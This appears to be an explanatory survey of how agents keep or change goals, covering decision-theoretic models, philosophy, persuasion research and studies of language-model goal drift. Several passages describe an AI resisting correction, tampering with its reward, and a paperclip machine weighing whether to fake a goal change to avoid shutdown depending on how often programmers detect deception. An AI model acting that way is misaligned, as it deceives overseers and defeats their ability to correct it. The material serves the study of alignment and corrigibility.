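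In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and also chooses which utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, by a factor γ (also between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to and including step t, and uₜ the agent's utility function when it chooses its action at that step. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *realistic* if it values an action by

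E[uₜ(hₜ) + γ × uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² × uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

where E stands for the average over possible futures, weighted by the agent's credences. A realistic agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever goals it has by then, but it scores the results by its present utility function. A *hedonistic* agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just afterwards:

E[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ × uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² × uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]

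Suppose a machine has enough wire to make six paperclips a day for two days. Its utility for each day is the number of paperclips it makes that day, divided by ten. On the first day, it can either keep this utility function or replace it with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Replacing it takes no time, so the machine makes six paperclips that day in either case. On the second day, it makes six more if it kept the old function. If it replaced the function, it is just as satisfied doing nothing, and we can suppose that it makes none. With γ at 0.9, the two choices have these values:

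| How the machine evaluates its choice | Keeps its utility function | Replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 |

The *ignorant* machine in the bottom row uses its present utility function but overlooks how the replacement would change its behaviour. It expects to keep making paperclips, so it is indifferent between the two choices and might ruin itself by accident. A realistic machine that cared only about the first day would also be indifferent, since it makes six paperclips that day whatever it decides.

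Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. A hedonistic agent can never do better than by adopting a utility function that is always satisfied. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only change itself in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster.

*Model-based Utility Functions* contains an earlier proof that an agent of this kind won't alter its utility function, on the assumption that the agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption, so their result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

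They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 forever by typing a command. A hedonistic agent uses the command, but a realistic one doesn't, because it can see that it would then play worse chess. However, the theorem doesn't rule out the realistic agent tampering with the chess program to receive the reward without winning, since that leaves its utility function unchanged.

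The result for realistic agents follows almost directly from how Everitt and colleagues define them, and they describe part of it as "nearly tautological". It is informative when compared with the result for hedonistic agents. Both kinds of agent can be equally intelligent, know the same facts and maximise without error, yet the realistic agent protects its goal while the hedonistic agent discards it, so intelligence alone doesn't lead to goal preservation. The model also assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions would alter it, which a real agent would have to find out.

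### When an agent would rather not learn

A realistic agent will protect a badly chosen utility function just as firmly as a good one, so Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist if its designers try to correct a mistake. They also see a problem for agents that are supposed to learn what to value. If learning replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it doesn't learn.

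The gardening robot did better by asking its owner about the old hedge before acting, because it was designed to want to do whatever its owner wanted.

Now suppose that we build a second robot whose present utility function gives 10 for removing the hedge, whatever the owner wants. If the owner objects, a built-in mechanism replaces this with a utility function that favours keeping the hedge. By its present utility function, removing the hedge without asking is worth 10. If it asks, there is a 30 per cent chance, as in the earlier example, that the owner will want to keep the hedge and the robot will end up leaving it alone:

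0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The first robot gains 3 by asking, and the second loses 3. If they both ask, they behave in exactly the same way afterwards. But before asking, the second robot has a reason to avoid its owner or disable the mechanism. The distinction between changing a belief about values and changing a final goal can therefore matter in practice, because the two designs give an agent different attitudes to learning.

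The first robot's utility function had the form U(w, i) = uᵢ(w), where i stood for what the owner wants. The hedonistic agent's utility function has the same form, except that i stands for the utility function the agent will have. More importantly, the hedonistic agent can choose i, while the robot can only find out what it is. If the robot could change the owner's wishes, the same formula would favour making the owner easy to please.

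### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom defends the *orthogonality thesis*, according to which almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He therefore can't assume that an intelligent agent has good reasons for its ends, and can appeal only to means-rationality.

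In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on Monday, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She spends Monday painting and doesn't press the button. On Tuesday she does no painting, but by then she no longer wants the wall to be blue. She doesn't seem to neglect a goal that she has on either day.

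Southan and colleagues don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but claim only that an agent that gives up a goal isn't being irrational about means. They say Gandhi's refusal seems obviously right because someone who believes that killing is wrong may have a moral reason not to become a killer, but Bostrom's argument is supposed to apply to agents with no moral beliefs.

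Critics reply that Marian's mistake happens on Monday, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows she won't get one unless she presses the button. People are irrational about means when they fail to take a step they know is necessary, and they can do this long before the goal itself fails. If Marian had thrown away Tuesday's paint on Monday, we would criticise her for it on Monday.

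Southan and colleagues answer that giving up the paint is different from giving up the goal. Depriving yourself of something you will need is normally irrational because you will later fail at a goal you still have. If you give up the goal itself, you fail at it only after it has stopped being your goal.

This answer would excuse too much. Suppose a parent wants their children to have the family home, knows that this requires a will, and never writes one. The parent dies and the children lose the house. The parent no longer has any goals by then, but still seems to have failed to take a necessary step towards something they wanted. Southan and colleagues could say that their principle covers goals that an agent abandons, not goals that end with the agent's death, but they would need to explain why this difference matters, since in both cases nobody has the goal when it fails.

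They have a stronger case if Marian gives up the goal at once instead of letting it lapse. Many philosophers read the requirement to take the means to one's ends as *wide-scope*. On this reading, it forbids having an end and believing that some step is necessary for it while not intending to take that step. Someone can comply by either intending the step or dropping the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the objection that this treats the two options as too similar. On the wide-scope reading, Marian is incoherent if she still wants a blue wall on Monday and won't press the button, but not if she stops wanting one right then.

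Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about what it is to have a goal. Another of Southan and colleagues' characters, Ronya, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Most people would see nothing wrong with this, because we usually want cake only if we will still want it when it arrives. But most parents want their children to be safe even if they themselves stop caring, and they would refuse a pill that made them indifferent. Bostrom's argument works for goals like the parents'. The realistic agent's formula treats every goal that way, because it scores all later steps by the present utility function, even those at which the agent wants something else.

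Southan and colleagues therefore seem right that having a final goal doesn't, by itself, commit every rational agent to keeping it. They don't show that an agent with an unconditional goal could give it up without a mistake. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, describes the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For instance, someone who wants to stay dry has such a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Pressing the button promotes a goal that Marian has on Monday, so on this view she has a reason to press it. (Sharadin's own target is a different part of Bostrom's argument, the claim that almost any goal gives a superintelligent agent reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.)

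The timing problem also relies on checking Marian's rationality one moment at a time. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum has argued that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. In *Rational Powers in Action III Instrumental Rationality and Indeterminate Ends*, he considers a person who would always rather go on listening to the radio than turn to a longer project. Each extra minute of listening is permissible, but someone who always takes it never carries out the project. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she is rational at every moment in them. However, his listener keeps the same end throughout, so his argument would need extending to cover Marian, whose end changes.

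A tendency to preserve goals may be enough for predicting what agents will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out how an agent would choose if its basic desires were picked at random. He finds that instrumental rationality biases such an agent towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom conjectured. This bias makes preserving them more likely but not compulsory, so Gallow's result doesn't conflict with Southan and colleagues' claim about what rationality requires.

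### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goals may sometimes do best by changing them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that adds to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and shows this to its opponents so that they are afraid to attack. Bostrom lists other cases. An agent may make keeping its promises a final goal so that other people trust them. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its utility function may take up more memory than it is worth, because the situations it covers will almost never arise.

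Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* that an agent can't just act as if it had a new goal, instead of adopting it, when other agents can see what its goals are. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to destroy everything you value unless you really change what you want.

Their longer example is a machine that cares only about paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes.

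We can add some numbers. Suppose that the machine would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept its original goal and stayed on, but that programmers who know about this goal will switch it off with a probability of 0.9. If it changes its goal, they leave it on, and it makes 500. By its original utility function, the options are worth

keeping the goal openly: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

changing the goal: 500

The machine could also pretend to change. If the programmers would catch it 70 per cent of the time and then switch it off, pretending is worth 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, and a real change is better. If they would catch it only 40 per cent of the time, pretending is worth 600. So the machine has a reason to change its goal only if the programmers are good enough at detecting deception. In the story, the machine considers pretending but rejects it as too risky.

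These cases don't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has altered itself. That assumption fails when other people can see the agent's goals and respond to them. The machine is still a realistic agent, and it changes its goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

After the change, the machine protects the new goal instead. Miller and colleagues describe it searching its own code for any hidden mechanism its earlier self might have left to restore the old goal. Returning the machine to its original situation would therefore not bring back its original behaviour, even though it changed its goal for purely instrumental reasons.

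How often an agent would change its goals to win trust depends on its surroundings. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent much more powerful than everyone else has no need to win anyone's trust, so it has no need to make such changes. An agent that faces a few powerful rivals will probably make some. Where many equally powerful agents compete to survive, they might give up nearly all of their original goals and end up with almost the same goals as one another. This last prediction is speculative, and it holds only if the agents can read one another's utility functions fairly well.

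### Why would the goal be fixed at all?

The argument for goal preservation assumes an agent that already has a definite final goal and plans according to it. Sceptics point out that the argument doesn't explain why an agent would have this structure. An agent's wants might instead keep developing with experience, like a Go player's sense of which moves are elegant.

Defenders reply that unstable goals tend to become stable. Suppose an agent's goal changes from time to time, and each day it has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way to fix its current goal permanently. If it does so whenever it can, the probability that it has fixed a goal within 300 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Once it has fixed a goal, it has no reason to undo this. Training or evolution might have a similar effect if agents that consistently pursue one goal achieve more than those that keep undoing their own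 work.

The calculation assumes that the agent would want to preserve whatever goal it currently has. But a keen Go player would probably refuse to keep today's sense of elegance forever, expecting to develop a better one after another year of play. We could say that the player has a fixed final goal, such as playing well, and that the sense of elegance is only an estimate of what serves it. But if all of an agent's goals are estimates like this, it isn't obvious what the fixed goal behind them would be. Evidence that language models drift away from assigned goals doesn't settle the question, because a model could drift from an instruction whether it has a different, fixed final goal or none at all.

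If agents have reason to protect only their final goals from change, designers might prefer agents whose goals are instrumental. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. This baker loses nothing if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. A restaurant cook who bakes the same cake for a customer wants it only as a means to running a good restaurant. The cook needs the oven for the next order and has to leave enough eggs for the other cooks.

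The cook is also easier to correct. If the manager says that the customer has cancelled, the cook has a reason to listen and stop, because finishing the cake would waste ingredients. The solitary baker has a reason to ignore the manager, or to lock the kitchen door to prevent interference. The cook needs no special rule about obeying managers, because making the cake is an instrumental goal that depends on the cook's beliefs about the customer.

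This openness extends only as far as the goal that the cake serves. If the cook's final goal is for the restaurant to succeed, the cook will accept news that a cake isn't needed but may fight a decision to close the restaurant. The cook may also ignore a manager whose judgement seems poor. To remove the first limit, designers would have to build an agent that treats every goal as a means to something further. Such an agent would face the difficulty Strohmaier and Messerli raised about preferences that always rest on other preferences. It could avoid this by treating the further purpose as something other people decide and it can only learn about, as the first gardening robot treats its owner's wishes.

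## How do information and persuasion change what people pursue?

The restaurant cook stops baking when the manager says the customer has cancelled. This news lowers the attainment value of the cake, while news that the oven was about to fail or that the eggs had run out would lower only the pursuit value of baking it.

The manager could instead repeat "leave it" until the cook gives in. This pressures the cook without giving a reason to stop, since the cook learns nothing about the cake, the kitchen or the customer. A threat of dismissal does give the cook a reason, though one unrelated to the cake. A cook with fixed values would respond to the news and to the threat, but it is less clear why such a cook would respond to repetition, except to end it.

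### How far information alone can go

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 1/2. (The model assumes she convicts when she is indifferent.) With no evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent.

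The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly. Suppose the investigation gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a share q of the innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, the judge's credence after this result is

P(guilty | result "guilty") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor designs an investigation that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction q of the innocent ones. After that result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least 1/2 as long as q is no more than 3/7. If the prosecutor sets q to 3/7, the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get the result "guilty". The judge convicts all 60 and acquits the other 40, whom she knows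 to be innocent.

No other investigation would produce more convictions. The judge's credence in guilt after the investigation, averaged over all defendants, must equal the 0.3 she started with. If she convicts a share c of defendants, with a credence of at least 1/2 in each case, then c/2 can't be more than 0.3, so c can't be more than 0.6.

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she still wants only to reach just verdicts, but the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. Without it, she acquits all 100 defendants and is right in 70 cases. With it, she convicts 60, of whom 30 are guilty, and acquits 40, all of them innocent, so she is still right in 70 cases. Her average credence in guilt also stays the same, so a survey of average beliefs would find no effect, even though the conviction rate rises from zero to 60 per cent.

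The prosecutor benefits because the judge's decision changes abruptly at a threshold. If the judge instead imposed a fine in proportion to her credence in guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever investigation the prosecutor chose. The university applicant also has a threshold, a one-third chance of being accepted. Suppose the university wants applications, but many potential applicants have a chance of only 0.3, so none of them applies. The university could honestly tell a tenth of them that it would certainly reject them. The chance for the rest would rise to 0.3/0.9, or one third, and they could all apply.

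Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the honesty requirement is a strong assumption, but argue that it roughly fits some real cases, such as drug trials that designers must register in advance. They also prove that a sender who can't commit to honesty never gains more from a rational listener, so 60 per cent is the maximum.

The figure also depends on the judge's values. If she thought that convicting an innocent person was three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, she would convict only if her credence in guilt was at least 3/4, and the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 0.3/0.75, or 40 per cent, of cases. Robertson shows that persuasion still works when the judge is extremely averse to losses such as a wrongful conviction, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate this aversion. A prosecutor who aimed for a credence of 1/2 when the judge required 3/4 would win no convictions.

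### Telling schoolboys what school is worth

A large field experiment suggests that people respond to information roughly as the formula for pursuit value implies. Jensen (2010), in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, surveyed 2,250 boys in the Dominican Republic who were in their last year of compulsory schooling. On average, the boys expected finishing secondary school to raise their monthly earnings at age 30 to 40 by 329 pesos. Jensen's household survey put the actual difference at 1,299 pesos, or 41 per cent.

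At randomly selected schools, interviewers told the boys the real figures. Four to six months later, the difference these boys expected had risen by about 366 pesos more than among boys at the other schools. Over the next four years, they completed 0.20 more years of schooling on average. This measures conduct, and Jensen checked it with the schools for 91 per cent of the boys.

The boys changed their estimate of the alternative more than their estimate of the goal. Compared with boys at the other schools, they lowered their expected earnings without secondary school by 284 pesos and raised their expected earnings with it by only 82. Asking only about earnings with secondary school would have missed most of the change.

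The effect on schooling differed with household income:

| Effect of the information | Poorer half of households | Less poor half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in monthly earnings from secondary school | +344 pesos | +386 pesos |
| Years of schooling completed | +0.04 | +0.33 |
| Share who finished secondary school | −1 percentage point | +5 percentage points |

None of the effects on schooling in the poorer half was statistically significant. In the less poor half, the effect on years of schooling was clear, but the effect on finishing school was only marginally significant. Both groups had revised their beliefs by similar amounts. Jensen's explanation is that poor families couldn't pay for school or borrow against their sons' future earnings. Alternatively, the poorer boys may have expected a smaller gain to begin with, so a similar increase persuaded fewer of them that school was worthwhile.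 In either case, the boys' values could have stayed the same. Jensen advises some caution because he didn't design the experiment to compare the two groups.

The interviewers may also have encouraged the boys to stay at school, which would be closer to pressure than to information. Among boys whose expected gain had risen by less than 1,000 pesos, Jensen found an effect of only 0.13 years, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that encouragement doesn't explain the result, because the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from the 0.20 years for all the boys.

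J-PAL's *Learning the Value of Education in the Dominican Republic* describes a later, larger version, in which researchers assigned about 600 schools with 43,000 students to one of three groups in 2015. One group watched videos about the benefits of education and about scholarships, another watched the same videos with wage statistics added, and the third watched no videos. Preliminary results suggest that the videos reduced dropout among eighth-graders. Comparing the two video groups could show how much the wage statistics matter.

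### Writing about why a subject is useful

Jensen's interviewers supplied facts that most of the boys didn't know. In *Promoting interest and performance in high school science classes* (Hulleman and Harackiewicz, 2009), students came up with the reasons themselves. According to *Focusing students' attention on the relevance of science improves educational outcomes* (2010), a blog post about the experiment, the 262 students, nearly all in ninth grade, each wrote between one and eight short essays over a semester. A randomly chosen 136 wrote about how the science they were learning related to their own lives, while the others summarised it.

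Among students who had expected to do badly, those who wrote about their own lives got grades almost two-thirds of a letter higher than those who wrote summaries, and reported more interest in science. The essays made no significant difference for students who had expected to do well.

At first sight, the pursuit-value formula predicts the opposite. If the essays raise the attainment value of doing well by 10, they add 9 to the pursuit value for a student who sees a 0.9 probability of success, but only 3 for one who sees a 0.3 probability. The formula can still fit if the confident students were already working hard, so that the essays could change only the other students' decisions. The essays may also have raised the less confident students' expectations of success.

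The increase in interest may mean that the students had come to value science for its own sake. But a student who has just noticed that biology explains a relative's illness may report more interest only because biology now seems useful. The essays may also have reminded students of uses they already knew about, which would fit Dietrich and List's model, where preferences change when different properties become salient. To find out whether the interest no longer depended on usefulness, researchers would have to persuade the students that the science was useless and see whether they were still interested.

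Later studies make the original effect look less dependable. FORRT's *Promoting Interest and Performance in High School Science Classes*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication, from 2017, with mixed results. The exercise again worked best for students at risk of doing badly. In *Identifying the Psychological Mechanisms of Utility-Value Activities to Inform Educational Research*, Silverman, Hulleman and Tibbetts (2023) studied 2,894 high-school students, some of whom spent 15 minutes online reflecting on how earlier students used mathematics. The final grades of those who did this averaged 75.32, against 75.25 for students who had summarised a topic and solved a problem. Reviewers for the US Department of Education noted in 2026 that the random assignment had been compromised, though the groups had started out similar. A single short session is also a much weaker treatment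 than several essays over a semester.

Attitudes have been no easier to change. *Classroom interventions have limited effects on undergraduates' domain-level motivation in STEM* combines 19 American field studies of new teaching methods and of exercises like these. On average, the interventions had a negligible effect on students' interest in science and technology subjects, their confidence, how useful they thought the subjects were, and whether they intended to continue.

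Reaching students through their parents seems to have changed their behavior more. For *Helping parents to motivate adolescents in math science*, Harackiewicz, Hulleman and Hyde (2012) sent parents two brochures and directed them to a website about how useful mathematics and science courses are. Their teenagers took nearly one semester more of these subjects in the last two years of high school than other teenagers did. However, some parents may have passed on the reasons while others may simply have insisted that their teenagers take the courses, and the number of courses taken doesn't show which happened.

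### Changed intentions and changed conduct

Many studies of persuasion measure what people intend to do, which is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. In the schools that J-PAL describes, more than 80 per cent of students said they planned to go to college, but only about half of the country's eighth-grade graduates reach the end of secondary school.

In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments to estimate how much of a change in intention carries over into behaviour. In each experiment, a treatment had strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group, and behaviour was measured afterwards. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about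 75 per cent of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 per cent.

Changing people's intentions therefore seems to change what they do, but by a little over half as much. Even this may overstate the influence of intentions, since a treatment can also affect behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching a skill. Webb and Sheeran found a smaller effect when people had little control over the behaviour, or when circumstances favoured habit. The poorer boys in Jensen's study may have had little such control. People who don't act on an intention may still want what they intended, so the gap between intention and behaviour is not evidence of a change in values.

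### Persuasion by conversational AI

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI systems have mainly measured attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how strongly people agreed with a political statement. Further training models to be persuasive increased their effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing them on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference.

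The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. This suggests that they mostly worked by changing beliefs, since people would take such claims into account even if their values were fixed. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge can't be misled on average, because the prosecutor has to report honestly and the judge knows how the investigation works. A voter who believes invented statistics has neither protection, so a model can move an audience's average belief in one direction.

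In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied AI persuasion during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, with about 2,300 participants, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. They measured candidate preferences and voting intentions, not actual votes. Models that weren't allowed to use facts and evidence were less persuasive, which again suggests that changes in belief contributed to the effect.

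Both studies' results can be explained by people recalculating which options serve the goals they already had. A voter may want lower prices throughout but change their mind about which candidate would bring them. The results don't rule out a change in basic values, because an agreement rating doesn't show why someone chose it. One test for such a change would be to tell participants which of the model's claims were false. If they accepted the correction but kept their new attitude, the false belief could no longer be supporting it. The test would also have to rule out that they had picked up other reasons in the conversation or hadn't reconsidered their attitude. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they may underestimate what current models can do.

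### Wanting less what is out of reach

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster uses the story to discuss people who stop wanting what they cannot get. He calls this *adaptive preference formation*.

Suppose the grapes are worth 10 to the fox, the effort of jumping subtracts 3, and the fox thinks it has an even chance of reaching them. Jumping has a pursuit value of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. After several failures, the fox puts its chances at 0.1, and the pursuit value falls to −2. The fox should walk away but still regard the grapes as worth 10. If they are now worth only 2 to it, the low chance of success has also lowered their attainment value. The formula doesn't allow for this, and neither does Lang and van der Torre's requirement that people still prefer what they wanted after learning that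 they won't get it.

If the fox has come to believe that the grapes taste sour, it may have correctly recalculated how much it wants them, based on a belief it had no evidence for. Its basic liking for sweet grapes hasn't changed, and the mistake is in how it formed the belief. But if the fox still believes that the grapes are sweet and has stopped caring about sweetness, its values have changed. The same is true of a rejected applicant who loses interest in scholarship without thinking any worse of the university. New information and fixed values can't fully explain either change.

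The fact that something is out of reach is sometimes evidence about its value. A rejected university applicant, for example, may reasonably conclude that they would have struggled with the course. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning by whether the preference reverses when the available options change. Someone who has tried city life and learned to like it won't stop liking it merely because they have to move back to the country. An adaptive preference is likely to reverse when the missing option becomes available.

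This is a problem for tests that restore an agent's old beliefs and check whether its old behaviour returns. If someone lowers the branch, a fox that wanted the grapes all along will jump, but so will a fox whose desire had shrunk and recovers once the grapes are within reach. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to measure the desire while the grapes were still out of reach, perhaps by checking whether the fox minded seeing another animal eat them.

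Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. Someone who does this for peace of mind has a reason for changing their desires, but the fox's desire shrinks without the fox intending or noticing it. So a change in what an agent wants for its own sake can be a means to another goal, as it was for the paperclip machine that changed its goal to win its programmers' trust, or it can happen without any plan.

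Jensen suggests that some Dominican schoolboys may have told interviewers that school didn't pay out of sour grapes, because poor grades or low income kept them from staying in school as they wanted. Low expectations could then be correlated with dropping out even if they had no influence on the decision. The estimated effect of the information avoids this problem because the information was assigned at random, regardless of the boys' circumstances.

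The poorer boys also provide a small test of whether being unable to continue at school makes boys play down its benefits. If it does, the information should have had less lasting influence on those who couldn't afford to act on it. Yet several months later, after the new school year had begun, it had raised the earnings gain they expected from school by nearly as much as it had for the less poor boys. They don't seem to have talked themselves out of believing that school pays. They may still have come to care less about what school would bring them, which a question about earnings would not measure.

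## What makes language-model agents change the goals they pursue?

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by writing text, some of which runs searches, makes trades or edits files. Researchers can run the same model many times on the same text, change one sentence, and compare what it does. This is close to returning a Dominican schoolboy to the day before he heard the wage figures and seeing what he would have done without them, which nobody can do. Such comparisons make it easier to show that a piece of text changed the agent's behaviour, but not always to show why.

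### Where an agent's goals come from

An agent gets its goals from several sources. In training, a model first learns to predict human writing, and developers then reward it for following instructions and completing tasks. The company that deploys it adds a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation. The user makes a request. The agent also reads text as it works, including web pages, emails, messages from other agents and its own earlier reasoning, any of which can suggest a goal.

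In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) uses the example of a drone to explain why safety depends on both goals and beliefs. The same drone could deliver a pizza or a bomb, and a pizza drone with a faulty map might leave the pizza in traffic. In a simple drone, as in the shopping agent written in GOAL, an engineer can correct the beliefs without changing the goal.

A language model receives instructions and information as one stretch of text, and the numerical weights that store what it has learned about the world also determine how it tends to act. A sentence meant as information can therefore work as an instruction, and training meant to teach a fact can change what the model pursues.

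If an agent changes the goal it pursues after reading something, the text may have given it a reason to change, or may have influenced it without giving a reason. An agent that keeps the same goal may have seen no reason to change, or may have failed to register the new information.

### Keeping an assigned goal and switching to a new one

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and no stock served both goals. The researchers measured *goal drift*, a gradual departure from the assigned goal, as

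drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent with 80 per cent of its budget in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

In one test, agents pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal to cutting emissions for 10 more. They counted an agent as having switched if its drift from the profit goal averaged more than 0.8 over those last 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the "thinking" version of Sonnet, which reasons in writing before it acts, usually switched.

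The models that kept pursuing profit seem to have failed to update, but the researchers had changed the goal by editing the original system prompt rather than announcing it in a new message. The transcript therefore read as if the instruction had always been to cut emissions and the agent had ignored it for 15 steps. Menon and colleagues leave open whether these models overlooked the instruction or noticed it but followed the pattern of their earlier actions.

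The models that switched may not have changed any goal they pursued for its own sake. If training had disposed them to follow whatever instructions were in the system prompt, profit and lower emissions were both derived goals, and only the instructions had changed.

Other tests put pressure on agents without changing their instructions. Agents with the profit goal received messages such as a report of contaminated groundwater near the company's sites. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for 10 steps. Several continued the drift as well:

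| Model | Keeps the profit goal under pressure | Keeps it after taking over a drifting run | Switches when the system prompt changes | Obeys the system prompt over a contrary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) | Yes | Not fully | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No | No | More often than any model outside the GPT family |

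The last column shows that obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt fairly well when a user contradicted it, but it still copied the drifting run.

An agent that changes its goal after taking over someone else's bad trades may have some reason to do so, and not just be influenced by them. The trades are no argument for cutting emissions, but a new employee might reasonably treat a predecessor's conduct as evidence of what the employer wants, and in these simulations agents that drifted received messages praising the change. It is harder to find a reason for the drift in another test, where agents were instructed in the system prompt to cut emissions for 32 steps and then return to profit. Models that took over such a run from GPT-4o-mini mostly recognised that the goal was now profit, but only some of their actions followed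 from that belief. They put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated its drift within 10 steps.

Agents sometimes appear to drift from a goal because they have misunderstood their instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to keep to the profit goal after a takeover, but did so consistently once the system prompt said explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

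Menon and colleagues also had models order the queue in a hospital emergency room. The system prompt told them to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to put the sickest first. Models recovered from a drifting run much better in this task than when managing a portfolio, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler. But the standard Gemini model and the thinking version of Sonnet, which had both resisted pressure to abandon profit, drifted under pressure in the hospital task. Menon and colleagues mention that models may be biased towards particular values. If so, an agent that moves the sickest patients forward may be acting on a goal from its training that conflicts with its instructions, rather than losing track of a goal.

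### When someone withdraws a reason

The citizen who wanted democracy both for itself and to fight corruption still wanted it after losing the second reason. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether models can likewise keep a conclusion after losing one of two reasons for it. In their simplest task, a model should choose whichever of three candidates has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score.

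All ten models chose correctly at first. After a reason was withdrawn, they were right in 93.1 per cent of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7 per cent of cases where it should stay the same. This gap suggests that the models often treated the loss of a reason as the loss of the conclusion. A model that dropped its answer whenever it lost a reason would also do well in cases where the answer should change, so the 93.1 per cent alone doesn't show good reasoning.

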